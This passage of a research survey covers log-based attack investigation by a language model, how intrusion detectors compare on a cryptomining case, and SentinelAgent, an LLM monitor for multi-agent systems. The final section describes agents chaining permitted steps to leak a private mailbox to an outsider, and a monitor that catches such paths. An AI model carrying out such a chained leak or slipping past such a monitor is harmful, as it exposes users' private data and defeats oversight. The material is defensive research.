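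*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (2026) presents ANCHOR, in which a language model investigates system logs and keeps a record of the case as it develops. In E5-CADETS, the intruder stopped on the evening of 16 May and resumed the next morning. ANCHOR had linked Nginx to the attack on the first day. When Nginx contacted a new address on the second day, ANCHOR recorded the contact as command and control in the same case.

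The final report contained 13 of the 15 known indicators of compromise, such as malicious files and addresses, but assigned 3 of those 13 to the wrong stage of the attack. An analyst who relied on the report's sequence could therefore misjudge how the attack developed.

These figures measure agreement with the documented attack, not faithfulness to a detector. The DARPA attacks have also been public for years, so a language model's training data may include descriptions of them, which the model could use to fill a gap in the log. Tests on unpublished attacks would rule this out.

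An attack report should support its claims about the attack with specific events that an analyst can look up in the log. If it also explains why the detector raised the alert, it should state how the score would change without those events, which an analyst can check only by running the detector again.

### When correct alerts do not help an investigation

*How Far Should We Need to Go* shows that even correctly flagged nodes can be a poor starting point for tracing an attack. Its evaluation uses data from two security services with about 15,000 users in total. In one case, an attacker compromised more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker got in through weak database passwords, disguised the malware as a normal database command and scheduled it to run repeatedly.

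A program that runs many times creates a new process, and so a new node, each time. The researchers therefore counted both the nodes that each detector flagged on one compromised server and the distinct entities behind them:

| Detector | Malicious nodes | Malicious entities | Harmless nodes | Harmless entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 27,329 | 112 | 39,817 | 321 |
| MAGIC | 14,808 | 125 | 112,846 | 9,854 |
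| KAIROS | 2,069 | 156 | 25,577 | 11,100 |
| Flash | 113 | 113 | 8,368 | 8,368 |
| ORTHRUS | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

NodLink flagged 242 times as many malicious nodes as Flash but found one fewer malicious entity. An analyst who traced each of NodLink's correct alerts separately would keep finding the same programs. NodLink's advantage over Flash is that its false alarms came from far fewer harmless entities, 321 compared with 8,368.

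In this run, ORTHRUS raised hardly any false alarms but flagged no malicious nodes, so the tracing stage could not recover the attack. One correct node can be enough to begin tracing. Over ten runs, ORTHRUS flagged an average of nine of the 31,729 malicious nodes. The researchers used each detector's default settings and adapted KAIROS to flag nodes, so its row does not reflect the summary graphs it normally produces.

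They suggest grouping processes that behave alike so that an analyst can inspect one from each group. On NodLink's false alarms, this reduced the number of items to inspect to about a third. They also propose treating groups of more than 20 processes as harmless, which lowered the false-alarm rate from about 25% to about 10%. However, this rule could discard the mining attack itself, because NodLink flagged an average of 244 nodes for each malicious entity in that attack.

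No form of tracing can reach events that are missing from the log. In another case, an intruder was already stealing information from a machine before anyone installed a detector, so the log did not contain the break-in. Backward tracing could lead to the earliest recorded malicious activity but not to the entry point. The training data also included the intruder's behaviour, which a detector could learn to treat as normal. ORTHRUS flagged none of the 16 malicious nodes, and KAIROS flagged two.

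### Paths through groups of language-model agents

*SentinelAgent* (2025) represents the activity of cooperating language-model agents as a graph of agents, tools and the messages between them, and looks for anomalies in complete paths as well as single nodes and edges. For example, one agent may read a private mailbox, another summarise the messages and a third email the summary to an outsider. Each agent may have permission for its own step, so the leak is visible only in the full path. A separate language model monitors the agents, applies security policies and can intervene. The paper demonstrates the approach on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, and presents traces back to the root cause as explanations. Here too, a trace may correctly show how the data leaked without showing what made the monitoring model raise the alarm.
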